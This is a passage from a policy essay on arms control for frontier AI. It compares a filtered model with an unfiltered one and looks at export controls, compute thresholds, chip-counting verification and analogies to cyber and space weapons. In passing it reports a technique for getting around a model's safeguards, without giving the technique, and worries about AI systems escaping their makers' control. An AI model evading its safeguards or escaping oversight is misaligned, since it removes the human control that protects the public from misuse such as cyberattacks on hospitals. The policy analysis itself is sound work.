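| Fable 5.2 | Almost certainly above | At least one, on Reason's reading | Depends on whether the safeguards count |
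| Mythos 5.2 | Almost certainly above | At least one, on Reason's reading | Weaponized |

A law that restricts model weights cannot treat Fable and Mythos differently, because they have the same training compute and the same underlying abilities. A law that restricts the whole product, including the filters around the model, can treat them differently, but the filters are easy to remove. Anthropic can switch them off without changing the weights, and a thief could copy the weights without the filters. A foreign observer would be as unlikely to notice that the filters were gone as to notice the 2008 software change to the American missile interceptor.

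The customer is a better basis for a distinction. Anthropic decides who may use Mythos by checking the organisation and its purpose, much as American exporters of hacking tools have to consider who is buying. A law could require such checks and penalise companies that ignored them, without defining a dangerous model very precisely. But a vetted security company could still employ somebody who used Mythos to break into a hospital, and the checks don't address risks inside Anthropic, whose own staff have access to the model without Fable's safeguards.

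According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the US government imposed export controls on the two models because of a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then added a classifier, a program that screens what passes through the model, which blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Both models were available again by 1 July 2026. In practice, officials seem to have cared more about what users could get a model to do than about its size or abilities.

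### Counting chips

At the end of their 2023 study of dual-use technology, Vaynman and Volpe predicted that attempts to limit AI would face insurmountable obstacles. AI is hard to limit by both of their measures, distinguishability and integration. The same model can serve a bank and an army, and AI is spreading through the whole economy and most branches of the armed forces.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also doubt that inspectors have the tools they would need. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no similar instrument that could reveal whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers are learning to interpret models' internal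 workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect instrument for detecting whether a system will do harm could not distinguish Fable's weights from those of Mythos.

Supporters of compute limits reply that inspectors can count the hardware without understanding the model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. A few companies design most of these chips, one company in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and a single Dutch firm builds the machines that print the most advanced designs. The chips sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. The 25,000 chips in the earlier example would draw roughly 35 megawatts including cooling, enough for a small town.

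Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard University, described in 2023 how such checks might work. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training. Developers would keep records that let inspectors confirm how those weights were produced, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

This reply works best for high thresholds. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty, would take 1,000 H100 chips about a month. Those chips would use less electricity than many factories, and newer chips would finish sooner. At 10²² operations, where the draft treaty's monitoring begins, a single server with eight chips could finish in about five weeks. The draft would therefore require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. As algorithms improve, governments will need lower limits, which are harder to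 check, to restrict the same abilities.

Counting chips also does not show what they are used for. A data centre can run a model for customers during the day and train a new one at night. Inspectors would need logs like the ones Shavit proposed to detect this, and a company might worry that the logs would expose its methods. This would again create the conflict that Vaynman and Volpe identified between detecting cheating and keeping secrets, but it would be milder because an outside count of chips would already limit how much anyone could hide.

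Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is convincing for military AI in general, and especially for small models that run on a drone. It is too pessimistic about limits on the largest training runs, because a rule that limits every such run, military or civilian, does not require inspectors to tell the two apart. Such a rule also stops harmless work, including research that might lead to the medical breakthroughs Casar hopes for, and governments may be unwilling to accept that.

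### The comparison with space and cyber weapons

The closest parallel is with cyber weapons. Mythos resembles the penetration-testing toolkit Metasploit, and a definition based on what either can do covers both defenders and criminals. A finished model, like an exploit, is also easy to copy. Counting data centres cannot reverse the spread of a model once somebody has published or stolen its weights.

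Before that point, AI is easier to control than an exploit, because nobody can train a model like Mythos on a single laptop. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's warning that AI advances in small laboratories, whereas nuclear weapons need heavy infrastructure. That is true of many new algorithms but not of the largest training runs. In this respect, leading models are closer to nuclear weapons, where inspectors track enriched uranium at a limited number of plants.

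A company that runs a model on its own computers can also watch how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it. The makers of Metasploit cannot do this with copies that people have already downloaded. Satellite operators can control their satellites, but foreign governments have to take their word for how they use them, and would have to trust Anthropic in the same way unless it let them see its records.

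Purpose-based definitions fit AI less well than they fit satellites. Russia and China could define a space weapon by what it was built to do, because they were worried about deliberate attacks. Sanders and Casar are also worried about systems that escape their makers' control. A developer might build such a system with entirely peaceful aims, and a definition like the one in the PPWT would leave it out.
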